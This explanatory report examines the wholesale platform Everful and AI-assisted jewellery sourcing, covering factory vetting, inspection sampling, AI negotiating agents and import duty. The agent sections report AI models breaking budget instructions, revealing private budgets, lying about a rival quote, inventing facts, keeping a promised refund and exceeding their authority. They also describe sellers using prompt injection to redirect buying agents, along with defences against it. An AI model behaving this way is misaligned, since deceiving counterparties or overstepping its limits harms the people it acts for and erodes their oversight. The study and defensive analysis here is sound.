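Online trends can end long before goods arrive. Xu and colleagues found that 99.5% of views for the Weibo hashtags came within 23.2 hours of posting. A style of earring normally lasts far longer than a hashtag, but a shop that reacts to a single day's excitement will almost certainly be too late. It would do better to look for a style that has grown for several weeks, and skip it if delivery would take up most of the remaining season.

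Other shops may be looking at the same trend. If Everful recommends the necklace to a hundred shops and many order it, they will compete for the same customers, and some will cut their prices. If the price fell from $20 to $12, the 500-piece order would make no profit on average and would lose $1,400 in the worst case. The $5 batches would still make an average profit of $1,167.

Zhou and colleagues point out that online rankings and recommendations can also distort the data behind them by creating feedback loops in a product's popularity. A hundred wholesale orders for a necklace on Everful would look like rising demand even if the shops hadn't sold any. Dropshipping orders are a better signal because a shopper has paid for each one. Everful could help by telling a shop how many others in its area have ordered the same item, but it doesn't mention this feature in its announcement.

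### Copied designs

A factory can copy a designer's earrings from the same photographs that made them popular. Matching software can make this worse, because the closest match to a picture of a designer's work may well be an unauthorised copy. The vectors measure only how alike two things look, not who made the design first or who has permission to sell it.

Copyright or a design patent may protect a designer's particular butterfly earring, though not the general idea of one, and trademark law can protect a logo or brand name. In the United States, a shop can be liable for selling an infringing copy even if it didn't know the item was infringing, and it may have to stop selling the goods. With the necklaces above, that could leave the shop with $2,000 of stock it can't sell from the 500-piece order, or $250 from a single small batch.

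The same software could help catch copies. Everful could compare each factory listing with brands' catalogues and registered designs, then have a person check the close matches. It doesn't say in its announcement whether it does this. The gift shop can run a rough check itself with an image search on the listing's photograph, looking for an earlier seller with a name attached to the design. It can also ask for a written promise that the seller will cover any legal costs. The promise helps only if the seller can pay, so the shop should try to get it from Everful and not just from a small factory overseas.

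## Vetting factories and inspecting goods

A shop that has found the right earrings still has to decide whether to trust the supplier. Buyers usually start by checking documents, which costs almost nothing, then move on to samples, a factory visit and a trial order. Software can do most of the document checking, but a person has to handle the goods to find out whether a clasp holds.

### Checking the company on paper

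The first document to check is the supplier's business licence. A picture of it isn't enough, because pictures are easy to edit. Buyers can look the supplier up in China's public register of companies, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. *Conducting due diligence in China*, from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, advises buyers to use the register to confirm the supplier's address, registration date, business scope and legal representative, and to check that the licence is still valid.

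Each company also has an 18-character code. According to Tianwen Wangluo (2026), a guide to trading with China, a company's code should begin with 91, while 92 marks a sole trader. No code contains the letters I, O, Z, S or V. The last character is a check on the other 17, and the check fails if any one character is wrong. Software turns each of the 17 into a number, multiplies it by a fixed weight, adds up the results and divides the total by 31. The remainder determines the last character.

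A seller using another company's licence passes all these tests, because that company exists and its code is valid. The best protection is to compare names. VeriSupplier's *China Supplier Due Diligence 2026* suggests asking whether the invoice and the bank account match the registered company. If the gift shop checks one company and is then asked to pay another, it should hold the money until it has a good explanation.

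The next step is to find out whether the seller is a factory or a trading company posing as one. China Checkup's *Due Diligence* recommends starting with the licence, which states the company's business scope. According to China Makers Hub, an anonymous guide, a manufacturer's scope includes words for producing or processing particular goods, while a trader's lists only activities such as sales and wholesale. This isn't proof, since a company can register to manufacture without owning a machine. Software can also check whether other sellers use the same workshop photographs, which would suggest that at most one of them owns the workshop.

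Export records can show whether the company has shipped similar goods before. eCommerce Fastlane's *SourceReady Review 2026* (2026), a promotional article, describes software that searches customs data for the brands a factory already supplies. But public US shipping records mainly cover sea freight, and a factory that exports through a trader may not appear under its own name. Earrings are light enough to send by air, so if the gift shop finds no record, the factory may still have exported similar ones.

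Yu, writing for the legal site China Justice Observer, says the business scope on a Chinese exporter's licence should include both the product and "import and export". A factory whose licence omits "import and export" may still be a good manufacturer if another company handles the export.

VeriSupplier checks, among other things, whether a certificate is expired, borrowed from another company or irrelevant to the product. Software can read the names and dates and, if the issuing laboratory's records are online, look up the certificate number. This should catch most forgeries, but it can't detect that a factory sent the laboratory a good brass earring and now uses a cheaper alloy.

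### Samples, visits and trial orders

*Inspect your imports*, Visser-Meijer's article for the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, recommends a "golden sample", a perfect version of the product. Ideally the factory, the inspector and the shop each keep one. Without it, they may argue later about details such as the shade of gold the shop ordered. A factory can make the sample with more care or better materials than it uses for the order, so the shop should compare the delivered goods with the sample and not just approve the sample beforehand.

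Misunderstandings can do as much damage as cheating. Sander Bisseling, who imports BMX bikes and clothing, told Visser-Meijer that he had quickly approved a drawing of a change to a production machine without realising how much else it would affect. The jumpers he ordered arrived with a completely different fit, though he was able to send them back for alteration. A language model could have compared the old and new drawings and listed the differences for him to approve.

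A site visit can show things that documents can't. Bureau Veritas' *Quality Inspection & Audits* describes technical audits, which check a factory's policies, procedures and records for evidence of consistent quality over time, and social audits, which include confidential interviews with workers. An auditor can also judge whether the machines and staff could plausibly produce the promised quantity. A video call costs less than a visit, but the seller controls what the buyer sees.

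Secret subcontracting is the hardest problem to catch, because a factory can pass its audit and then send the work to a cheaper workshop. A visit before the order won't reveal this, but an inspector who visits during production might catch it by checking whether the shop's half-finished necklaces are on the factory's benches. Visser-Meijer describes checks of materials and tools before production, checks for defects during it, and a final inspection once the factory has made everything and packed at least 80%. If the goods are ready stock, only the final inspection is possible.

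The final step is a trial order. Everful's low minimums make this cheap, since ten pairs of earrings at $1.67 a pair would cost about $17. The buyer should place the order through the normal channel without mentioning a test, so that the factory has no reason to pick out its best pieces. The factory can still send good earrings first and worse ones later, so the buyer has to keep checking after the trial.

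### What Everful discloses

Everful calls its factories "vetted" and says it continuously scores each one using quality data from its own inspections. It doesn't publish its criteria, the score a factory needs to stay in the network, or how many goods are defective.

Everful also doesn't say whether it visits the factories. To reach more than 30,000 in less than two and a half years, it had to add at least 1,000 a month. Visiting each one once would have meant about 50 visits every working day. A well-funded company could do that, but it would probably have mentioned such a large operation in its press release.

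Accepting 30,000 factories is also a lot if the standards are strict. Jasper Delisse, whose firm inspects goods in Asia, told Visser-Meijer that perhaps one or two in every 20 Chinese manufacturers could meet northern European customers' needs. At that rate, Everful would have had to consider 300,000 to 600,000 factories. Delisse sells inspections and may be too pessimistic. Still, for many factories "vetted" probably means that Everful checked documents and product data, and that physical inspection starts only when a customer orders something.

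Other sellers publish more about defects than Everful does. VVIC, a Chinese clothing wholesale platform, advertises a defect rate of 3% or less, but doesn't say whether it measures this before or after its inspectors remove bad pieces. Jingsourcing's *Quality Control* lists free replacements for defects found in its warehouse, and a replacement or compensation for defects that customers report with evidence within what appears to be 15 days of delivery. Everful could publish similar terms without revealing anything about its software.

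Customer reviews provide little evidence about quality. Gridinsoft's *Everfulwholesale.com Suspicious Shop* (2026), an automated check of Everful's website, reported an average of 4.5 out of 5 from 414 reviews. It also called the site a "suspicious shop" and gave it 20 out of 100 for trust. The low score is weak evidence against Everful because the scanner penalised the site for being only nine months old, and just one of the 27 security services it consulted raised a warning. The page's warnings about counterfeits describe a type of website and aren't findings about Everful's.

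In the one full review on that page, a customer who placed two large orders in April 2026 wrote in mid-May that only 2 of 55 parcels had arrived and that support staff kept promising to escalate the problem. Gridinsoft's *Factorypricejewelry.com Reviews* (2025) includes a June 2025 complaint from a customer who said they received a low-quality knockoff of the item pictured on Everful's former site. They said one employee offered a free return and another then asked them to pay return postage of almost half the price.

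Two complaints can't show how often things go wrong at a company that ships millions of pieces, but they suggest what to test. The gift shop could order a few styles, compare them with the photographs and ask to return one pair before placing a larger order.

### Sampling a batch

Inspectors rarely check every piece in a large batch. They usually take a sample under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for deciding whether to accept a batch. Batch size and inspection level determine how many pieces to check, according to QCADVISOR's *Welcome to the World of Quality Control*. General Level II is the normal choice, and Jingsourcing uses it.

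The buyer also picks an acceptance quality limit, or AQL. Suppose the gift shop orders 500 necklaces and sets an AQL of 1.5%. At Level II, the inspector picks 50 at random, preferably from several cartons so that the factory can't put the best ones on top. The batch passes if no more than two are defective. Buyers often set separate limits for major and minor defects, since a scratched box matters less than a broken clasp.

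An AQL of 1.5% is roughly the defect rate at which batches will usually pass, but an accepted batch can have a higher rate. A batch of 500 necklaces has about a 96% chance of passing if 8 are bad, and about a 10% chance if 50 are.

Sampling works much worse for small orders. The table applies the same plan to three batch sizes, each with 10% of its pieces defective. In the two smaller batches, a single defective piece in the sample fails the batch.

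| Pieces in the batch | Defective pieces | Pieces checked | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | 8 | 40% |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% |

For the batch of 50, the chance that the first necklace checked is good is 45 out of 50. If it is, the chance for the second is 44 out of 49, and so on. Multiplying eight of these fractions gives about a 40% chance that all eight necklaces checked are good. The inspector would have to check 18 necklaces, more than a third of the batch, to have at least a 90% chance of finding a bad one. Even a batch with only one defective necklace has a 16% chance of failing under the plan.

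Cost is the other difficulty. Guided Imports' *What to Do When Your Supplier in China Sends Defective Products* puts an independent inspection at a few hundred dollars. A $300 inspection would cost more than a batch of 50 necklaces at $5 each, so it makes no sense for the gift shop to hire its own inspector. Ties Coolen, who runs an inspection company, told Visser-Meijer that a buyer can afford to gamble on a $3,000 order, but that inspection practically pays for itself once an order reaches $10,000 to $15,000.

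### Pooling inspections to score factories

A company that buys for many shops can estimate a factory's defect rate more precisely by combining inspections across orders. If Everful checks eight necklaces from each of 25 orders of 50 from the same factory, it inspects 200 pieces. Suppose 20 of them, or 10%, are defective. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 200, or about 2 percentage points. With eight pieces from a single order, it would be almost 11 points.

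Vetting and inspection are the strongest reasons to buy through an intermediary. A gift shop wouldn't place 25 orders just to find out whether a factory is reliable, but it can benefit if 24 other shops have already bought there. Everful can also inspect ready stock before dividing it among shops. If a factory has 400 finished necklaces, one sample of 50 can cover eight shops' orders.

The benefit depends on volume, which may be very low at many of Everful's factories. At the network's average of about 167 pieces a month, a factory would take seven or eight months to fill 25 orders of 50 pieces. If a tenth of the factories made 90% of the goods, the rest would average about 19 pieces a month and take more than five years to fill the same number of orders. Checking every piece at one of these slower factories would produce 200 results in less than a year, but "continuously scored" would still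 be an overstatement.

A sensible scoring system would give small samples little weight. Suppose the average defect rate across all factories is 4%, and the software starts each new factory with an imaginary record of 2 defects in 50 pieces. If a factory then has 1 defect in its first 8 real pieces, its score becomes 3 out of 58, or about 5%, even though its actual defect rate is 12.5%. After 25 defects in 200 pieces, which is also 12.5%, its score would be 27 out of 250, or about 11%, because the real results far outnumber the imaginary ones. Everful hasn't explained its method and may use a different one.

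Old results can also hide a sudden change. If a factory with 4 defects in 200 pieces switches to a cheaper clasp and 4 of the next 40 pieces fail, the recent defect rate is 10%, but the combined rate is only 3.3%. Giving recent inspections more weight would catch the change sooner but would also make the score fluctuate more.

New products raise a similar problem, because a factory that makes good hoop earrings may be bad at setting stones. Its score for hoops is only a rough guide to the quality of its first zirconia pendant. Everful's website advertised more than 5,000 new items a day, according to the June 2026 Gridinsoft page. Examining a sample of each for ten minutes would take more than 100 people working full time, so Everful probably lists most of them without examining a sample.

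The gift shop can ask Everful how many pieces from the chosen factory it has inspected in the past six months, how many were defective, and whether any were the product the shop is ordering. If Everful hasn't inspected any, the shop could place a smaller first order.

### How many inspectors Everful would need

If inspectors spent 30 seconds on each of the 5 million pieces Everful ships in a month, the work would take about 41,700 hours, or about 260 full-time inspectors working 160 hours a month. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and it leaves little time for unpacking, taking photographs or recording defects. At 90 seconds a piece, Everful would need about 780 inspectors.

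Sampling would reduce the work, but by less for smaller batches. At 30 seconds a piece, the plan in the table would require about 26 inspectors for batches of 500 and about 42 for batches of 50. Batches of ten would require 208, because inspectors have to check eight of every ten pieces.

These numbers are only feasible if the goods are brought to the inspectors. Visser-Meijer reports that a pre-shipment inspection takes at least half a day, plus travel. If Everful sent someone to a factory for each of 100,000 monthly orders of 50 pieces, it would need at least 2,500 inspectors. It almost certainly does most of its checks in warehouses, as Jingsourcing does. Goods shipped straight from a factory to a shopper would miss this check, so a shop that dropships has reason to ask whether its orders pass through a warehouse.

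Everful could probably afford to check every piece. If an inspector costs $1,000 a month, which is also an assumption, 260 of them would cost $260,000 a month, or about 5 cents of the 33 to 67 cents that Everful might keep on an average piece. Careful inspection could therefore be one of the company's strengths without involving much AI, but relying on so many inspectors would weaken the claim that Everful has turned an overseas team into software.

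### Cameras that look for defects

Cameras could reduce this labour, and factories already use them. Vision Systems Design's *Shelfmark Secures $3.5M to Expand AI Manufacturing Inspection Solutions* reports that Shelfmark's cameras and software have helped more than 40 manufacturers detect defects with 99.5% accuracy. On the podcast *Quality during Design*, UnitX's chief executive claimed that its systems let through up to ten times fewer defective products. The podcast also reports that scrap fell by about 50%. Both sets of figures come from companies selling the equipment.

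The meaning of 99.5% also depends on what Shelfmark counted. If one piece in 200 is defective, a camera that passes everything is right 99.5% of the time but catches no defects. The figure could instead mean that the system catches 99.5% of defective pieces and wrongly rejects 0.5% of good ones. In that case, if 2% of Everful's 5 million pieces were defective, the system would catch 99,500 of the 100,000 bad pieces and reject 24,500 good ones. About a fifth of the rejected pieces would be fine, so a person would still have to check them, but that would mean checking 124,000 pieces instead of 5 million.

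Everful's goods are harder to inspect than those on a typical production line. Shelfmark's system inspects materials that move past the camera in a continuous sheet. Maneva, another maker of inspection software, has customers in steel, lumber and meat processing, according to BetaKit's *Maneva raises $27-million USD Series A to expand AI vision in manufacturing*. In each case, the system inspects much the same product all day. An Everful warehouse might receive ten butterfly earrings, then six hair clips, then a bag, and some designs will never come back.

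That variety matters because conventional inspection systems take months and huge budgets to set up, according to CREATE-X's *Allus AI*, a profile of a startup from Georgia Tech's entrepreneurship programme. The startup aims to cut the setup time to minutes but has not yet done so. Newer models that can compare two pictures without special training may suit Everful better. They could check each piece against the listing's photograph and flag a missing stone, the wrong colour or a box of hoops labelled as studs.

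Some defects don't show in a photograph. Reflections on shiny metal can hide scratches, and one picture can't show the back of an earring as well as the front. More importantly, photographs don't show whether a clasp is weak or how long the plating will last. Jingsourcing, which sells sourcing services and so benefits from such stories, describes products that passed independent inspection and then fell apart in use. But any check based on appearance, including a person's 30-second glance, can miss these defects.

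This problem is particularly serious for jewellery because its value depends on materials that look alike. *上海市市场监管局发布珠宝玉石市场监督抽查情况*, a notice from the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation about spot checks on jewellery, reported that 16 of 100 batches failed because the sellers had misnamed them. One pair of earrings sold as synthetic zirconia contained glass. The regulator had targeted products that drew many complaints, so the failure rate for jewellery in general is probably lower. Its laboratory used tests such as infrared spectroscopy, which identifies a material by the infrared light it absorbs.

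Everful wouldn't need to run tests like these on every $1.67 earring. It could test a few pieces from each new product, then retest at random and whenever a factory changes its price or supplier. It could also add customers' complaints to each factory's score, since plating that wears off after three weeks will look fine in the warehouse. In its announcement, Everful mentions only its own inspections as the source of its quality scores.

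## Agreeing terms and following up orders with AI agents

Suppose the gift shop wants its own version of the bow earrings and has found a few factories it trusts. The owner asks for 200 pairs like the ones in the photograph but smaller, in gold, on the shop's own card, for under $3 a pair and by 20 April. Turning that request into a delivered order takes perhaps 20 small tasks, mostly reading and writing messages.

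Everful says its agents "manage all communications throughout each order". It hasn't published how they work, whether they bargain over prices, or which decisions an employee has to approve. The table gives one sensible way to divide the work between an agent and a person.

| Step | What the agent needs | What the agent does | When a person approves | Does Everful say its agents do this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
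| Write the specification | The request, photograph, quantity and deadline | Lists every detail a factory needs and asks the shop about gaps | Before any factory sees it | No |
| Ask for quotes | The approved specification and a list of vetted factories | Sends each factory the same questions in its own language | Only before sharing the shop's artwork | Probably, as part of communications |
| Compare the replies | Every quote, with its units and extra charges | Works out total costs and delivery dates | When choosing a factory | No |
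| Negotiate | Rival quotes, a target price and something to trade | Makes counteroffers | Before accepting a deal | No |
| Confirm | The specification and the factory's final offer | Drafts the order and checks each line | Before the order and deposit go out | Yes, the messages |
| Chase progress | Dates for materials, plating, packing and dispatch | Asks for dated photographs and reports missed dates | Not needed | Yes |
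| Handle a delay | The shop's last useful date and the cancellation terms | Finds the cause and collects options | Before accepting a new date or a refund | Yes, the messages |

### From a request to comparable quotes

The owner's request leaves out the size of the bow, the metal under the gold, the thickness of the plating and the type of post. An agent may fill these gaps with plausible guesses, which the factory will treat as the shop's instructions. The agent should mark each line of the specification as given or assumed, so the owner knows what to check. Quantities need particular care because 200 pairs is 400 earrings, and a factory that counts single earrings could read "200 pieces" as 100 pairs.

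Translation can introduce the same kind of mistake. It is safer to keep numbers, units and dates in a fixed table and translate only the labels. Every factory gets the same questions, so someone who reads Chinese can check the wording once and the agent can reuse it.

The replies will probably arrive in different forms. Suppose three factories answer.

| Factory | Quote | First order | Repeat order |
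|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.10 per earring, card included | $440 | $440 |
| B | $1.70 per pair, 15 cents per card, $120 for a mould | $490 | $370 |
| C | $18 per dozen pairs, card included, minimum 300 pairs | $450 | $450 |

Factory C has the lowest price per pair, at $1.50, but would leave the shop with 100 pairs it didn't want. Factory A is cheapest for a single order. If the shop reorders once, B becomes the cheapest, at $860 for both orders against $880 from A. The agent should pull the right numbers out of the messages, and an ordinary program should do the arithmetic, because it won't multiply incorrectly.

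The agent also has to wait for all three replies, and many agents have been bad at this. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which agents chose restaurants and building contractors for customers. The agents picked the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never picked the third. Replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying last. The benefit to customers also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

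Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait for other quotes before choosing. Buyers don't have to rely on that, because software can hold back the quotes until a deadline, say 48 hours after the request, and then show the agent all of them at once.

### Bargaining over the price

Companies already let software bargain with suppliers. In 2022, Walmart began using a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't handle one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). A $440 earring order is similar, since an hour of a skilled negotiator's time could easily cost more than the discount.

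The same paper describes a contest, led by MIT researchers, to find out which instructions make a good negotiating agent. The 253 entrants came from more than 50 countries. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so only the instructions differed. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but got worse terms in them. Forceful agents got better terms, although the two sides together gained less. This suggests that the gift shop's agent can be firm while it has three comparable quotes, because it would still have two others if one negotiation failed. If only one factory can make the shop's clasp, a friendly approach is probably better than pushing for the last few cents. The agent in the best all-round entry had instructions to prepare before negotiating by working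 out its goals, its price limits and what the other side was likely to want. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its rivals.

AI agents don't always stay within a budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over cars, electronics and property. They tested 50 products at five budget levels, with instructions to reject any deal above the budget. Every model sometimes broke that rule. GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.36% of cases, OpenAI's o3 in 2.73% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 11.76%. This happened only when the budget was below the list price.

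Buying agents also bargained less when they had larger budgets, and some models paid more than the list price when their budget was 20% above it. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buying agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The gift shop's limit of $3 a pair comes to $600, which is $160 more than Factory A's quote. The shop would do better to give its agent a lower target, such as $420, and keep the $600 limit in a separate payment system that the agent can't read.

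A weaker model also costs its user money. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself, which would add at most about $9 to the earring order. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 earned 7% to 14% less, so a factory using a weak model has more to lose from this kind of bargaining than the shop does.

These were simulations, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with no human approval once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

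Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, which seems to conflict with the results of the MIT contest. But the contest held the model constant and attracted people who were trying to win, so it was much more likely to detect an effect from instructions.

The people with the weaker model didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and the others rated theirs at 4.05. A shop's satisfaction with its agent's prices is therefore weak evidence that the prices are good, and the shop would learn more by occasionally getting a quote from another seller.

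Newer models may bargain harder, and not always honestly. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, had Claude Fable 5 run a simulated one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. With any model, a buyer can use software to block messages that cite a quote missing from the buyer's records. The gift shop has real quotes to use, and a factory that catches the shop's agent lying may not offer good terms again.

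### Sellers that manipulate the agent

A seller can also attack the agent directly through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message or product listing in the hope that the model will follow them. The entry that claimed the most value in the MIT contest used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered anything worse than those positions. The opposing agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with.

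Bansal and colleagues tested cruder attacks, along with tactics that also work on people, such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash generally resisted the attacks but was vulnerable to the strongest injection in the restaurant test. The study used fixed attacks on a simulated market, and a real seller could keep changing its wording until an attack worked.

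One defence is to separate reading the factories' replies from choosing among them. A first model reads each reply and fills in a form with the price, quantity, date and extras. A second model, or a plain program, chooses among the forms without receiving the original replies. The form has no field for an instruction to ignore the other factories, so the instruction isn't passed on. A false price or a fake certificate would still get through, so the buyer needs the factory checks as well.

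### Confirming the order and handling a delay

Agents sometimes invent facts. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* reports that a Claude agent running an office shop made up an account on the payment app Venmo. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed it had been busy moving house. That claim was harmless, but an invented delivery date or warranty could cause harm.

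The agent can guard against this by linking each line of the order to the message in which the factory agreed to it. Software then flags any term with no linked message and any number that differs from the approved specification. The owner reads the flagged lines, the quantity, the total and the name on the bank account, which should take a couple of minutes.

Once production starts, the agent asks for evidence at each stage, such as a dated photograph of plated bows next to the shop's card, rather than accepting a message that the order is "almost finished". The agent also needs a limit on how often it writes, because a factory's sales staff would soon stop answering one that wouldn't stop haggling. Zhu and colleagues found that weak buyer agents often kept haggling after the seller had given its lowest price, until the researchers' 30-round limit ended the conversation.

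Suppose Factory A reports that its plating line has broken down and offers 5% off for a ten-day delay. The discount is worth $22, but the delay will cost the shop $360 in takings if it loses 30 sales at $12 each before Mother's Day. The agent can set out those figures and ask what faster shipping would cost, or whether half the order could leave on time. But the owner should choose, because only the owner knows that the earrings were meant to be the centre of the window display.

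### Agents that run a whole shop

A sourcing order takes weeks, much longer than the few minutes of a bargaining test. Anthropic's Project Vend is closer to that kind of work. In the project's first phase in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to be worth hiring.

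Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, in which weekly losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to look up the supplier's price and delivery time before quoting a customer. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also kept the agent away from any payment page, so a person had to approve each purchase.

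Adding an AI manager helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and missed many of the same problems. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A second agent is therefore a weak substitute for a person, at least when both agents use the same model.

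Reporters who set out to trick the system did worse damage. Futurism reported that the version in a newspaper's office started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Later models earn more in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers that may be dishonest and dealing with late or failed deliveries. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 and ChatGPT 5.2 earned $3,591. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a 2026 contest between rival machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*. Because the machines competed with each other, that was a different test, and the increase isn't a clean measure of progress.

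In the same tests, agents also broke commitments. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar but kept the money. In the contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Both models were trying to maximise a bank balance. A company that judges its purchasing agent only by money saved could encourage similar behaviour towards factories and shops.

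Andon Labs has also moved from simulations to a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that its agent, Luna, handles stock, prices and dealings with suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in the company's businesses directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People still do the physical tasks.

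For paid work more generally, the best current measure is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

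The index doesn't test purchasing. A freelancer delivers finished work that the client can inspect, while a buyer depends on what a factory does over several weeks. Writing to a factory is also much easier than most freelance projects. The score shows how quickly agents are improving, but not how often the gift shop's earrings will arrive as ordered.

### How small errors add up

An agent can be very reliable at each task and still get many orders wrong. If an order takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, that falls to 36%, and at 99.9% it rises to 98%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

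Checks can recover much of the loss. Suppose 15 of the steps come before the order goes out, and a person then compares the draft order with the approved specification. About 14% of drafts would contain an error. If the person catches and fixes four in five of these, the share of orders that go entirely right rises from 82% to 92%. Checking all 20 steps equally well would raise it to 96% but take far more time, and the owner would probably stop reading carefully after the first few requests for approval.

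If Everful handled 100,000 orders a month, that single check would cut the number of orders with errors from about 18,000 to 7,600. At two minutes an order, checking would take about 21 full-time employees. That is a small team for a company of this size, so it is reasonable to ask Everful whether it has such a team.

A spending limit, by contrast, reduces the cost of mistakes but not how often they happen. If the agent types an extra zero and orders 2,000 pairs from Factory A, the bill is $4,400, and a $600 limit would block the payment. If that happened in one order out of 100, the limit would save an average of almost $40 an order. An order for 200 single earrings would look like a bargain, but the limit wouldn't block it because it costs only $220.

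The spending limit has to be in the payment system, because the budget tests show that an agent may ignore a limit in its instructions. It should cap total spending over a period as well as the size of each order, or the agent could place ten $500 orders in a day. A list of approved payees would have stopped the PlayStation purchase, but a $600 limit might not have.

### Who has to keep an agent's promise

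Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the gift shop's agent accepts Factory A's offer, the shop may well have a contract under that law. After Project Deal, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong for ordinary contracts.

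The shop can't shift the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Andon Labs seems to take a similar view, since it, rather than Luna, formally employs the shop's staff.

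The outcome is less clear when an agent exceeds its authority. In Project Vend, the shopkeeper began negotiating an hourly wage with an employee, although it had no permission to hire anyone. When a human employee makes a deal without permission, the employer may still have to honour it if the employer gave the other side good reason to think the employee had permission. A court could treat an AI agent the same way. The shop's private $600 limit might then stop the payment without cancelling the contract. To reduce that risk, the agent should tell each factory in its first message that only a written order approved by a named person will commit the shop.

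Who is responsible for a mistake by Everful's agent depends on who the seller is. If the shop buys the earrings from Everful, which buys them from the factory, Everful should be responsible for mistakes in its agent's messages to the factory. It would have to supply 200 pairs even if its agent had ordered 100. If Everful only arranges a sale between the factory and the shop, the shop could have to accept terms it never saw, and pursue an overseas factory if those terms turned out to be wrong. Before approving a customised order, the owner should check the terms of sale for the seller's name and get that company to confirm the quantity, specification and delivery date in writing. A delivery date that an agent gives in a chat may be only an estimate.

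## Paying duty and answering for product safety

Everful says it "handles fulfillment end to end". For a box of earrings going from Yiwu to a shop in Ohio, Leeds, Lyon or Turin, that should include a Chinese export declaration, freight, an import declaration, duty and import tax, and delivery to the shop. It should also include returns, such as faulty pairs.

The importer of record is legally responsible for declaring the goods and paying duty on them. In the United States, the importer has to take reasonable care when declaring the product's tariff code, value and country of origin, and customs can demand unpaid duty years later. Britain and the EU place similar obligations on the importer or whoever makes the declaration.

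In its announcement, Everful doesn't name the importer of record or say whether its prices include duty. It also gives no terms for lost parcels, late deliveries or refunds. Stanciuc reports that Everful ships the goods itself, but a company can book the freight and still leave the customer responsible for importing the goods.

Other sellers' terms vary. Under Amazon's *International Shipping Terms & Conditions*, the buyer is normally the importer of record for goods sent out of the United States, even when Amazon collects the import charges at checkout. XYELEMENT, a jewellery seller that ships from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Shanghai, includes US duty and sales tax in its prices for orders sent by standard shipping. Who pays the duty depends on the incoterms, a set of standard shipping terms, according to Shopify's *Duties and import taxes*. The seller pays under "delivered duty paid", while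 the buyer pays under "delivered at place", and the carrier may then add a fee for handling the payment.

A price that includes duty doesn't prove that anyone paid the right amount. A freight company can offer a cheap all-in rate by declaring a $334 box as worth $50. If the gift shop is the importer, customs can ask it for the unpaid duty and a penalty. If a courier or customs broker asks for the shop's tax number or a signed power of attorney, the shop is usually about to become the importer. The shop should ask for a copy of the customs entry, which shows the importer's name and the declared value.

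The importer also has first claim on any refund. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Customs opened a system for refund claims on 20 April, but only importers of record can apply, according to ShipStation, which makes shipping software. If a supplier had acted as importer and charged a shop higher prices, the shop could only ask the supplier to share its refund.

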